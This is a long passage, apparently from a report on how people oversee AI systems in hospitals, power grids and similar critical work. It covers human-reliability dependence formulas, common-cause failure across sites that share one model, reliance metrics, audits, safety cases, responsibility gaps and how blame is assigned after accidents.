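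A man checking his own tax return illustrates the degrees of dependence between checks. If he adds a column of figures from the top twice, dependence is high, and he will probably repeat any mistake. If he adds it from the bottom the second time, dependence is low, though he may still misread the same badly written 3 as an 8. If he waits a day and starts afresh, his arithmetic is practically independent, but he will probably misunderstand an ambiguous instruction on the form the same way again. If he takes false but believable expense records to an accountant, dependence is complete, because the accountant has no way of catching the error. An operator who approves an AI agent's plan after reading only the agent's own account likewise has no way of catching a believable error in that account.

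Analysts choose the level of dependence by judgement. Swain and Guttmann advise them to assume more dependence when tasks are close together in time and space, when the tasks belong to the same function, and when the people involved have similar training and status. They also advise picking the higher level when in doubt between two. By the first criterion, analysts should assume more dependence when a reviewer sees an AI's answer beside the scan while reading it.

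### The worked example with dependence

The reviewer's nominal miss rate, N, is the chance that she misses an error when the earlier task doesn't influence her. For each level of dependence, THERP has a formula that converts N into a higher conditional miss rate, the chance that she misses an error given that the earlier task has failed. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reprints the formulas from the 1983 handbook. The table applies them to the AI that is wrong in 2% of cases and the reviewer with an N of 1%.

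| Dependence | Conditional miss rate | With N = 1% | Undetected errors | Per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.02% | 20 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 5.95% | 0.12% | 119 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 15.1% | 0.30% | 303 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 50.5% | 1.01% | 1,010 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 2% | 2,000 |

Even low dependence makes undetected errors six times as common as you would get from simple multiplication. High dependence makes them fifty times as common, and the reviewer then removes only about half of the AI's errors.

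The formulas can also guide spending. Suppose the hospital trains its reviewer until her nominal miss rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. Undetected errors would fall by 90% if she and the AI were independent, but at moderate dependence they fall by about 5%, from 303 to 287 per 100,000, because nearly all the remaining misses come from the dependence. Moving from moderate to low dependence without the extra training would cut them by 61%. She might reduce her dependence by looking at different evidence or by reading the scan before she sees the AI's answer, although cognitive forcing did not help the doctors in the heart-sound experiment.

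None of this predicts what a real reviewer would do. Swain and Guttmann built THERP for human tasks in nuclear plants, whereas software doesn't get tired or anxious, and its mistakes may cluster on types of case that no operator would find odd. The numbers behind the levels are weak even for human tasks. Yang and Park point out that each formula places the miss rate a fixed fraction of the way from N to certainty: 5% at low dependence, 14.3% at moderate and 50% at high. Swain and Guttmann chose these fractions to give believable answers, after rejecting a version that put low dependence at 25% because the jump from zero looked too large. They called the values interim, but analysts still use them more than forty years later.

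Yang and Park have begun to measure these percentages, using records of students who started up a simulated reactor. They looked at pairs of steps where a student could fail both. In the eight pairs they list, the estimates run from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's figure for moderate dependence. But each estimate rests on one or two students who failed both steps, out of 12 to 16. The list also omits pairs where no student failed both steps, which would show no dependence. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary.

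Their approach can at least be tried on people who work with AI. In the British eye-tracking study described earlier, readers' miss rate on cancers that the AI had not marked rose from 29% without the AI to 61% with it. That is 45% of the way from 29% to 100%, which is close to high dependence on THERP's scale. The figure is rough and comes from a small study, and it captures only the influence of the AI's output, since the 29% already reflects how hard those cancers were.

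The NRC has since issued a dependence model, part of its newer IDHEAS approach, that doesn't rely on fixed percentages. The analyst asks how the first failure changes the context for the next task, works out which parts of that task it affects, and recalculates the chance of failure. This seems a better fit for AI because a wrong "low risk" label changes a nurse's context in ways an analyst can list: she visits later, expects a stable patient, and has a reason to explain away a fast pulse. The analyst would still need data on how much each of these matters.

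### When many sites use the same model

Failures in different places can also depend on each other. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several things meant to back each other up. Nuclear engineers have modelled these failures for decades, mainly in equipment, such as when the same maintenance mistake affects two pumps.

A widely used model assumes that some share of all failures, β, affects every copy of a system at once. Suppose a hospital has an AI system and a backup, each with a 1% chance of failing seriously in a given year. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same year is 0.01%. If β is 10%, shared failures alone have a probability of 0.1%, and the total is about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent failures. Two products from different vendors may be built on the same underlying AI model without the hospital knowing, and β could then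 be much larger than 10%.

Now suppose 20 hospitals each run a single AI with the same 1% yearly chance of a faulty update. On average, one hospital is affected every five years, whether they buy 20 different products or all buy the same one. With different products, the faults nearly always strike one hospital at a time, and its neighbours can help. If all 20 share a model and its updates, nothing happens in most years, but about once a century all 20 go wrong together. Tests at any single hospital would give equally good results in both situations, so they would not reveal this risk.

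The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysing incidents at nuclear plants, lists common-cause failure and human reliability as separate topics. A shared AI model links the two, because the same wrong output reaches reviewers at every site and may mislead them all in the same way. Engineers estimate β for pumps and valves from records of past failures. A hospital that buys an AI system usually has no such record, so it would have to ask the vendor who else uses the model, what it is built on and whether updates reach everyone on the same day. Staggering updates is an easy precaution, since the vendor can stop the release to the other eighteen hospitals if a fault appears at the first two.

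### Measuring reliance

The joint accuracy of a person and an AI doesn't show why the pair does well or badly, so researchers also measure appropriate reliance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as intervening on wrong outputs while trusting an AI that is working well. To measure it, researchers record each person's answer before showing the AI's. They then calculate how often people switch to the AI's answer when only the AI was right, and how often they keep their own when only they were right.

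| | Switch when the AI is right | Keep own answer when the AI is wrong | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Never follows the AI | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Switches on a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| People in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets | 34% | 80% | 114% |

The two rates add up to 100% for anyone who can't tell good advice from bad, however trusting or stubborn they are. The amount above 100% measures discernment, and the balance between the rates measures willingness to follow the AI. The people in the last row had a little discernment, but they settled only about 52% of their disagreements with the AI correctly. The AI was right in about 62% of those disagreements, so they would have done better to follow it every time.

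The rates can be calculated only when the correct answers are known, and in many critical processes those answers come late or never. The rates also give a missed tumour the same weight as a missed bruise.

Users' own assessments are no substitute for measuring performance. In a 2025 study by the research organisation METR, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

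### Measuring oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish three levels, each harder than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy also requires appropriate reliance. An organisation that states which level it claims to reach knows what to measure. For a handover, it would measure the time until the person has control and whether the process stayed within limits meanwhile. For error detection, it would measure the share of faults caught and the number of sound outputs overridden. For synergy, it could use Schlicker and colleagues' criteria, which compare the pair with the AI alone and the person alone.

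They also break monitoring and intervention into conditions that a tester can check one at a time. The overseer has to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. She then needs the authority and skill to act, and an action must still be feasible. A failed test is much more useful when it shows which condition was not met. In the earlier examples, the grid operator lacked information about what the agent's plan relied on. The doctors had the mismatched pictures in front of them but failed to notice or interpret them, so a better screen might not help.

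This framework has several layers of oversight. A radiologist corrects a single report in real time, a developer or safety officer looks for drift across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer enforces rules and contracts. Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. That is a useful finding, but filling in the template can't show that the oversight it describes would catch problems.

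*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report requested by the Air Force Research Laboratory, treats people and AI systems as a team. It calls for better measures of what the team achieves and of how it works, including how well people understand the situation, whether their trust matches what the system can do, and how heavy their workload is. The report is largely a research agenda.

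In the grid control room, someone who follows Gaube and colleagues' definition would check whether overloads became rarer or less severe, while a researcher interested in teamwork might freeze a simulation at 14:30 and ask the operator what the agent is assuming about the southern line. The simulation gives an answer the same afternoon, without the long wait for serious failures. But a team may understand the situation perfectly and still lack the time or authority to act. Because the aim is to prevent harm, measures of teamwork are worth using where someone has shown that they predict harm. Researchers have hardly begun to test this for AI agents.

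### Monitoring after deployment

Tests before installation cover one version of the AI, one group of people and one mix of cases, and all three change. The simplest way to keep testing is to have a reader who doesn't see the AI's answer check a random sample of all cases, which extends the random checks suggested earlier for deferral.

A hospital that audits only a few cases a day can take weeks to notice that its AI has become less reliable. Suppose it audits ten cases a day and an update doubles the AI's error rate from 2% to 4%. In the 50 days after the update, auditors would check 500 cases and expect to find 20 errors, compared with 10 at the old rate. If the hospital raises an alarm at 16 or more errors, it has roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 84% chance of noticing the change. Ten hospitals that run the same version and pool their audits would get the same result in five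 days. Sharing a model therefore exposes hospitals to the same failure, but it also gives them the best way to find it if they share their data.

Auditing the AI alone would repeat the mistake of scoring the parts separately, so the hospital should also record what the reviewer did with each error. These records give the conditional miss rate directly. Swain and Guttmann wanted analysts to use such data instead of their formulas wherever it existed.

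Studies of high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with few accidents, suggest near misses as a further source of data. The organisations studied include aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe described one of their habits as a preoccupation with failure, meaning that staff report near misses and managers treat them as signs of weakness. A reviewer who catches a wrong AI result has had a near miss, but most workplaces would take the catch as a sign that the system works and forget about it. A log of these catches would show which types of case the AI gets wrong. It would leave out the errors that nobody caught, so the random audit is still needed to find those. The studies can't prove that the habits caused the safety, because the researchers picked these organisations for their good records.

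### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. British regulators have long required them for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) examines how this kind of engineering, drawn from systems such as aircraft flight control, could support the safety frameworks that AI developers write.

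For the hospital, the main claim might be that no more than one patient in 1,000 receives a wrong result that nobody catches. It could rest on two narrower claims, that the AI is wrong for at most 2% of this hospital's patients and that reviewers miss at most 5% of those errors. The two rates can be multiplied to give one in 1,000 because the 5% is a share of the AI's errors, not of all patients. The silent run would provide the evidence for the first claim, and a joint test would provide it for the second.

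To be 95% confident that reviewers miss no more than 5% of AI errors, the hospital would have to test them on at least 59 errors with no misses, or 93 with only one. If the AI makes errors in 2% of cases, collecting 59 errors from ordinary work would take about 3,000 cases. Planting known errors in a simulated worklist is faster. Given how people have done in experiments (the programmers missed 61% of hidden faults), the hospital would probably fail, and a simulation would reveal this without harming patients.

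Engineers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument. For example, the reviewers may have been more alert because they knew they were being tested, the planted errors may be more obvious than real ones, or the vendor may have updated the AI since the test. The engineers must answer each defeater or narrow the claim, for instance to adult patients only.

Writing the argument down lets a critic see which step the conclusion depends on most. The argument can still be wrong, and a team that wants to install a system can write a persuasive case for it.

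### Which methods have evidence behind them

| Method | Where it has a track record | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial of people with AI | Medicine, including breast screening | Settings where serious failures are too rare to count |
| Joint Activity Testing | Several laboratory experiments by its developers | Predicting results in live use |
| THERP's dependence formulas | Four decades of use in nuclear plants, with values nobody has properly validated | Any use for a person who checks an AI |
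| Common-cause models | Pumps, valves and other equipment | Many sites that share one AI model |
| Rates of reliance | Experiments with known answers | Routine monitoring, where answers come late |
| Gaube and colleagues' framework | Four cases worked through on paper | Showing that it reduces harm |
| Safety cases | Nuclear sites, oil platforms | Systems that learn, and the people who oversee them |

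THERP's formulas are widely used, but that doesn't validate them. Joint Activity Testing is newer but has a better claim to validity for AI, because testers observe the behaviour that the formulas only assume.

Tests of AI agents lag behind tests of AI that gives advice. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found 13 reports that met its criteria. Only two evaluated nurses and AI working together on live tasks, and none evaluated what happened after an AI-related error, including who was held responsible and whether the patient had any redress.

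## Who is responsible when a shared decision goes wrong?

Suppose the grid operator approves the agent's plan at 15:05. The repair crew has told her that the southern line will be out until 17:00, but nothing on her screen shows that the plan depends on that line. At 16:00 the northern line overloads, protective equipment disconnects it, and a town loses power for two hours.

Asking who is responsible could mean four different things. One is causal contribution, or whose actions made a difference to the outcome. The operator's approval did, and so did the agent's plan, the schedule that nobody corrected, and the designer's decision to leave the plan's assumptions off the screen. Blame takes more than that. It is usually fair only if a person knew what she was doing, or should have known, and had control over it. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and a company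 can be liable for harm that was nobody's fault. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for what happened, which the grid company owes the town even if all its employees acted sensibly. (Writers use these words differently. *Owning Decisions*, for example, uses "accountability" for the practice of assigning blame or penalties.)

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Several people's work led to the outage, and each could say that somebody else should have caught the problem. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, called this the problem of many hands. AI increases the number of people and organizations involved. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a crash in a partly automated car may involve the driver, the carmaker, two software suppliers, other drivers whose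 data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards, manage traffic and license drivers.

An organisation can address the problem of many hands by deciding in advance who checks what. Gaube and colleagues argue that somebody has to assign oversight because it doesn't arise by itself. If the grid company had made one person responsible for confirming repair times, investigators would at least know where to start.

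*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that learning machines make responsibility harder to assign. Normally, if a candle burns as it should and sets fire to the house, the owner is responsible, and if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Everyone knows how a candle should behave. An operating manual provides the same knowledge for a complicated machine, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the user.

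One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that learns from traffic in the building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he loses money because he misses a meeting. The manufacturer wrote a sound program, but the lift has since changed its own settings, so nobody could have predicted what it would do. It also learns by trial and error, which makes some mistakes unavoidable. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to take responsibility for what it does. He thought society must either live with this responsibility gap or give up the machines, and that giving them up was unrealistic.

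Matthias argued that putting an expert in charge of every decision can't always solve the problem, because people build many of these machines for cases where no expert is available, or where the machine is too fast for a supervisor to follow or has better information. Some systems do keep an expert involved, and a radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish and German screening studies. But an expert who is present may still miss the machine's mistakes, so her presence doesn't prove that she had control.

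Unlike the lift Matthias describes, many of today's AI systems don't change between updates. Their makers still can't predict each answer, but they can often measure how frequently the answers are wrong. Matthias thought such statistics irrelevant, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. His argument seems weakest here, because someone who knows the error rate and goes ahead has made a decision that others can judge.

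### Did somebody choose to deploy it?

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* summarises the argument that people who deploy a system they neither understand nor control are responsible because they chose to deploy it. A driver whose brakes fail can't stop the car, but he is to blame for the crash if he knew the brakes were faulty when he set out.

This works well for reckless choices. But suppose careful testing shows that a hospital's doctors misdiagnose 4% of patients alone and 2% with an AI system. Installing the system is a good decision, so it is hard to blame the managers for the remaining errors. It is also hard to blame the doctors if nobody could reasonably have caught those errors. Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault, such as when a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Patients already accept something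 similar with the side effects of well-tested drugs. The harmed patients would still be owed an explanation, and perhaps money, but it isn't obvious that there should be somebody for them to blame.

Two other responses accept that there is a gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that gaps can sometimes be welcome, because they spare people the burden of choosing between terrible options. This comforts the people spared the choice more than the person harmed. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes that the people involved voluntarily share the responsibility, even where nobody could prove that they owed it. One of its cases is a radiologist who defers to an AI whose answer she can't check. The proposal would give patients someone to turn to, but if only the radiologist volunteers, she ends up answering for decisions that the vendor and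 the hospital also shaped.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that the debate has treated several problems as one. They distinguish four:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom it is fair to blame | An avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to each other | A doctor who can't tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis |
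| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's AI system |
| Active responsibility | People who know about their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to act on it | Engineers who look only at the technical benefits |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, which makes it easier to see what a proposed remedy can do. Software that explains a diagnosis may help a doctor answer her patient, but it doesn't establish who deserves blame. Making manufacturers pay regardless of fault would compensate the patient without explaining anything. A government could require its supplier to open the system to outside scrutiny, but that wouldn't address the problem of engineers who never think about harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticise people who expect a single technical or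 legal fix to close all four gaps.

A gap in blame matters even to someone who cares little about punishment. If everyone involved in a system can count on a good excuse, they have less reason to make it safe. People who have suffered harm may also look for a scapegoat.

### Can an organisation be responsible?

When no individual seems to blame, the organisation may be. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right, because a group's decisions can differ from those of its members. Suppose three hospital managers agree to switch on an AI system only if it is accurate enough and the reviewers have enough time.

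| | Accurate enough? | Enough time? | Switch it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on the two conditions and follow the result, the hospital switches on a system that two of the three would have left off. If the reviewers then run out of time, B can say she warned about it, and A and C can say they judged the question honestly. The fault may lie in how the committee decides, and only the hospital can change that. A hospital can also pay compensation, explain what happened and apologise years after everyone involved has left.

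According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, List extends the comparison to AI systems, suggesting that they might be responsible in the way organisations are. This is much harder to accept, because a hospital has money and people who can speak for it and change its procedures, while the grid agent has neither unless someone supplies them.

Assigning responsibility to an organisation doesn't entirely solve the problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and companies can create gaps in blame, with or without AI. If a hospital, a software vendor and the developer of the underlying model are all involved, each can blame the other two. Holding the hospital responsible is still reasonable when it chose the system and set the staffing, but that shouldn't excuse a manager who ignored a clear warning.

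### When the wrong person takes the blame

Blame can also fall too heavily on a person who had little control over what went wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

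In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a valve in the reactor's cooling system stuck open and let water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light went out when the command to close was sent, whether or not the valve had closed. They believed that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission concluded that the operators' actions had turned an incident into a serious accident. It also found that poor training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room had contributed to those actions, so "operator error" only partly explains the accident.

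The operators did contribute causally, since the core would probably have survived if they had left the emergency cooling alone. Moral crumple zones are hard to spot because the last person to act usually did make a difference, and an investigator who looks only at the final step will find that person's contribution. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a related problem, in which an organisation gives a person a duty without the authority to carry it out. Poorly designed oversight may put many people in this position at once, and Gaube and colleagues warn that it creates an illusion of human control.

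### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular in debates about autonomous weapons, where critics worried that a person who merely pressed a button would count as being in control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions:

1. **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
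2. **Tracing.** Its actions lead back to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects.

In the grid example, the operator's approval satisfies neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition. Tracking fails because the agent doesn't respond to the delayed repair. It would also fail if the operator needed to protect a hospital's supply and the agent couldn't take that into account. Tracing fails if the operator has never learned where the agent gets its repair times and nobody else in the chain understands the risk.

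A system can also satisfy both conditions without a human in the loop. A protective device disconnects an overloaded power line faster than anyone could approve the disconnection. Engineers chose its limit to keep the line from overheating, and they understand what happens when it acts. The main practical attraction of the account is that it doesn't require more human approvals.

It is hard to say whose reasons an agent should track. Operators of neighbouring grids may want different things, and an agent that tracks one operator's reasons may ignore the other's. An organisation could also try to meet the tracing condition on paper by sending someone on a course and naming them as the person who understands the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci still see meaningful human control as the best framework for addressing their four responsibility gaps together. *Realising Meaningful Human Control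 Over Automated Driving Systems* applies the framework to cars.

### Who can defend the judgement?

Tracing assumes that someone can tell where a judgement came from. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) argues that this becomes difficult in close collaboration, where human and AI contributions are hard to separate. A person may write every sentence of a report whose main idea came from the AI, or the AI may write most of the text to carry out a plan the person had already formed. Asking "Did you use AI?" can't distinguish these cases. Ye would rather ask whether somebody understands the judgement, endorses it and will answer for its consequences.

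One of Ye's examples is peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication. In 2026, ICML, a large machine learning conference, banned AI use in one of its two reviewing tracks. It used hidden prompts to detect violations and rejected hundreds of submissions linked to reviews that appeared to break the rule. Detection can show that a model was involved, but not whether the reviewer could defend the criticism. On Ye's account, a reviewer may use an objection that an AI suggested if she has checked it and agrees with it, but not one that she can't evaluate.

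Rules about AI use can also lead people to hide it. Ye describes interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists used AI for drafting and translation but hid it from colleagues who might have thought them lazy. An editor then can't discuss which uses are safe. Ye suggests that institutions identify the few decisions that a named person must be able to explain and correct, and let people disclose AI's help without automatically losing credit.

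For a hospital, asking people to defend their judgements seems more useful than having them tick a box on a form. A radiologist could be asked to explain why she thinks a shadow is harmless, whoever noticed it first. But people can defend judgements that are wrong. In the experiment with hidden software faults, programmers were usually confident in code that contained a fault. A reviewer could also ask a chatbot to prepare her defence. Ye's position paper has no data, so nobody yet knows whether people make better judgements when they are asked to defend them.

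### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer try to calculate how much a person contributes. Their 2018 model asks how much of the variation in the final action remains unexplained once someone knows everything the automation did. Where the automation only gives a classification and the person takes the final action, the formula is:

human responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final action, Y is the automation's output, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1, and a certain choice has 0. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains when the output is known.

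Suppose an AI outputs "stop" and "go" equally often, and the operator follows it 95% of the time in both cases. Her actions are also split evenly, so H(Z) is 1. The uncertainty about her action that remains once the AI's output is known is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29, which is also her score. If she follows the AI 70% of the time, she scores 0.88.

The score depends on how predictable her actions are, not on whether they are right. Suppose the AI is correct 90% of the time, equally often for both outputs:

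| What the operator does | Follows the AI | Score | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows it | 100% | 0 | 90% |
| Overrides half of its errors and nothing else | 95% | 0.29 | 95% |
| Overrides it at random, one time in 20 | 95% | 0.29 | 86% |
| Overrides it at random, three times in ten | 70% | 0.88 | 66% |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 0 | 10% |

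The careful operator and the one who overrides the AI at random one time in 20 get the same score, although the careful one improves on the AI's decisions and the random one makes them worse. The operator who always does the opposite of what the AI recommends scores zero, because anyone who sees the AI's output can predict her action. For an operator who always says "go", the score is undefined because both entropies are zero.

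In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students play quality inspectors in a factory. The students judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle, with the help of a red or green signal from a classification system. For students with a harder version of the task and an accurate system, the best possible use of the signal would have produced a responsibility score of 12%. Their actual score was 46%, and they would have done better by always obeying the signal.

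A low score is more informative than a high one. Douer and Meyer calculate that when the automation is more than twice as good as the person at telling the two kinds of case apart, the person's share of responsibility falls below 20%, even if she has the final say and uses the advice perfectly. Her share can be the same whether she has to approve an action or can only stop it. An organisation that cites "a human in the loop" as its safeguard could use the score to check whether that human changes anything. Using it as a target would be a mistake, because the easiest way to raise it is to disagree at random. The method also needs many decisions made under stable conditions, so it reveals little about a single accident.

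*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) separates a person's influence on a single event from the quality of her judgement. One measure compares her overall estimate of the situation with the estimates supported by her own information alone and by the system's alone. If a doctor's examination suggests a 20% chance of a bleed, the AI's finding suggests 90%, and the two together imply 69%, the AI has influenced the estimate more than she has. The other measure rates how reasonable her action was, given everything she knew at the time.

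The Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011. It had failed to act on a warning from its own systems, and its chief executive resigned. Suppose only 2% of such warnings are real, checking one costs 1 unit, and missing a real one costs 30. Ignoring a warning then costs 0.6 units on average, less than checking it, so a manager who ignores one acts reasonably even if it turns out to be real. If missing a real one costs 200, ignoring a warning costs 4 units on average, and the manager should check.

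The measure of reasonableness is e raised to the power of the chosen action's expected value minus that of the best action. Ignoring the warning in the expensive case scores e⁻³, or 0.05. Counting the same costs in units ten times as large gives a score of e⁻⁰·³, or 0.74. An expert witness could make the same decision look foolish or sensible by choosing the units. The underlying comparison of costs is sound, and an investigation could use it without the score.

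### How people assign blame

The public and juries don't calculate each party's share of the information when they assign blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had two drivers, one driving and the other able to step in, and either could be a human or a machine.

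Awad and colleagues found that when a human and a machine shared the driving and only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more. When both made mistakes, for example when the machine drove badly and the human failed to step in, people blamed the machine less. This is roughly the moral crumple zone that Elish described, and it is the usual pattern when oversight fails. Awad and colleagues worried that the public would underreact to faults in automated cars and that juries would therefore set safety standards poorly.

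People can also be quick to blame machines. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* presented people in the US, Japan and Germany with a story about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Many were willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* similarly found that people wanted to punish automated agents, although they doubted that the punishment would achieve anything. These results may differ from those for the car crashes because the weapon acted on its own, whereas the human in the car missed a chance to prevent the death. Most AI in critical processes is more like the car, in that a human has a chance to intervene.

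In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice before a patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce the blame.

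In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), participants acted as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. In a case about a brain bleed, they sided with the patient less often when told how often the AI raised false alarms.

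These people read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear witnesses, lawyers and each other. But doctors who expect such verdicts have a reason to follow an AI even when they think it is wrong. In the German screening study, radiologists rejected about half of the AI's alerts. Fear of a lawsuit could have led them to accept all of them. Only about a fifth of the alerts they did accept led to a cancer diagnosis, so most of the women flagged by the extra alerts would presumably have been healthy.

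## How is accountability checked, and what does the law require?

A jury or a regulator can judge a shared decision fairly only if somebody can work out how the people and the AI system reached it. That is often hard afterwards. The vendor may have updated the software since the accident, and a radiologist who reads dozens of scans a night is unlikely to remember one months later. Accountability therefore depends heavily on what the organisation chose to record before anything went wrong.

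### Reconstructing a missed finding

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department at night with a headache after a fall. An AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans gives his scan a score of 0.24, below the hospital's alert threshold of 0.30, so the scan joins the ordinary queue. The radiologist on duty opens it 70 minutes later and reports it as normal. In the morning the man collapses, and a second scan shows a large bleed. A colleague goes back to the first scan and sees a thin line of blood.

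An investigator would have to establish five things:

| What to establish | Where to look | What it might show here |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI produced | The tool's log, with the software version | A score of 0.24 and no alert |
| What the radiologist saw, and when | The log of the image viewer | She had the scan open for 45 seconds, with no alert and no score on the screen |
| What authority and time she had | Protocols, the rota, the queue | She could order another scan, but she was covering two hospitals and 31 scans were waiting |
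| Who set the threshold | Minutes and change records | A committee raised it from 0.20 to 0.30 in March, after complaints about false alarms |
| Who owned the process | The hospital's register of AI tools | Nobody, since the previous owner left in June |

An investigator who stopped at the second row would blame the radiologist, who would then become a moral crumple zone. But the fourth row shows that the old threshold would have produced an alert. At 0.20 the tool flags 95% of bleeds and 12% of other scans, and at 0.30 it flags 90% and 5%. If the hospital takes 10,000 head scans a year and 500 show a bleed, the committee's change spared staff 665 false alarms a year but left 25 more bleeds without an alert. That may have been sensible, since constant false alarms teach people to ignore alerts. But a reader who sees no alert may also look less carefully, as the British breast-screening readers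 seem to have done. The investigator should find out whether the committee knew that more bleeds would go without an alert and whether it told the radiologists.

Gaube and colleagues work through a similar head-scan case in their framework. They separate the people who do the task from those who oversee it, such as a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift. They also list the time available for review and the communication channels between the two groups. If the hospital had kept such a document up to date, somebody would have noticed the vacant post in June.

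### What logs, owners, reports and audits can establish

Logs are good evidence of when things happened, and they can prove which version of the tool ran and what score it gave, but not that the radiologist looked at the right part of the image. The radiologist could have been on the phone for part of the 45 seconds the scan was open.

A written record of the decision fills some of that gap. Huang and colleagues propose that accountants record their own estimate, the AI's output with a source for each claim, the checks they made, and a signed conclusion explaining which advice they accepted or rejected. They warn that an auditable process can still produce poor judgements, that compulsory checks can become a formality, and that a mistaken first estimate can anchor later judgement. They treat the signature as a decision about who is responsible, which is a separate question from whether the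 procedure improves judgement. They have not yet tested the latter on working accountants.

Naming an owner for an AI system makes it clear who is accountable for it. *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), a commentary from the US research organisation RAND, recommends that every AI system have one documented human owner, "not a committee". It describes research in which making people accountable for their performance or accuracy reduced automation bias, while knowing more about AI did not reliably do so. That finding supports holding the person who makes each decision accountable, but it is weaker evidence for relying on an owner who is not involved in those decisions.

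An owner also needs enough power to change the threshold, switch the tool off or pay for a second radiologist at night. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says organisations that offer their organisation chart as proof of oversight should be able to show a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the event that triggers an intervention, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

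Holding the wrong person accountable can be worse than holding nobody accountable. RAND describes a fatal 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car's automated system failed to identify a person with a bicycle and did not brake. Yet the case ended five years later when the person behind the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment.

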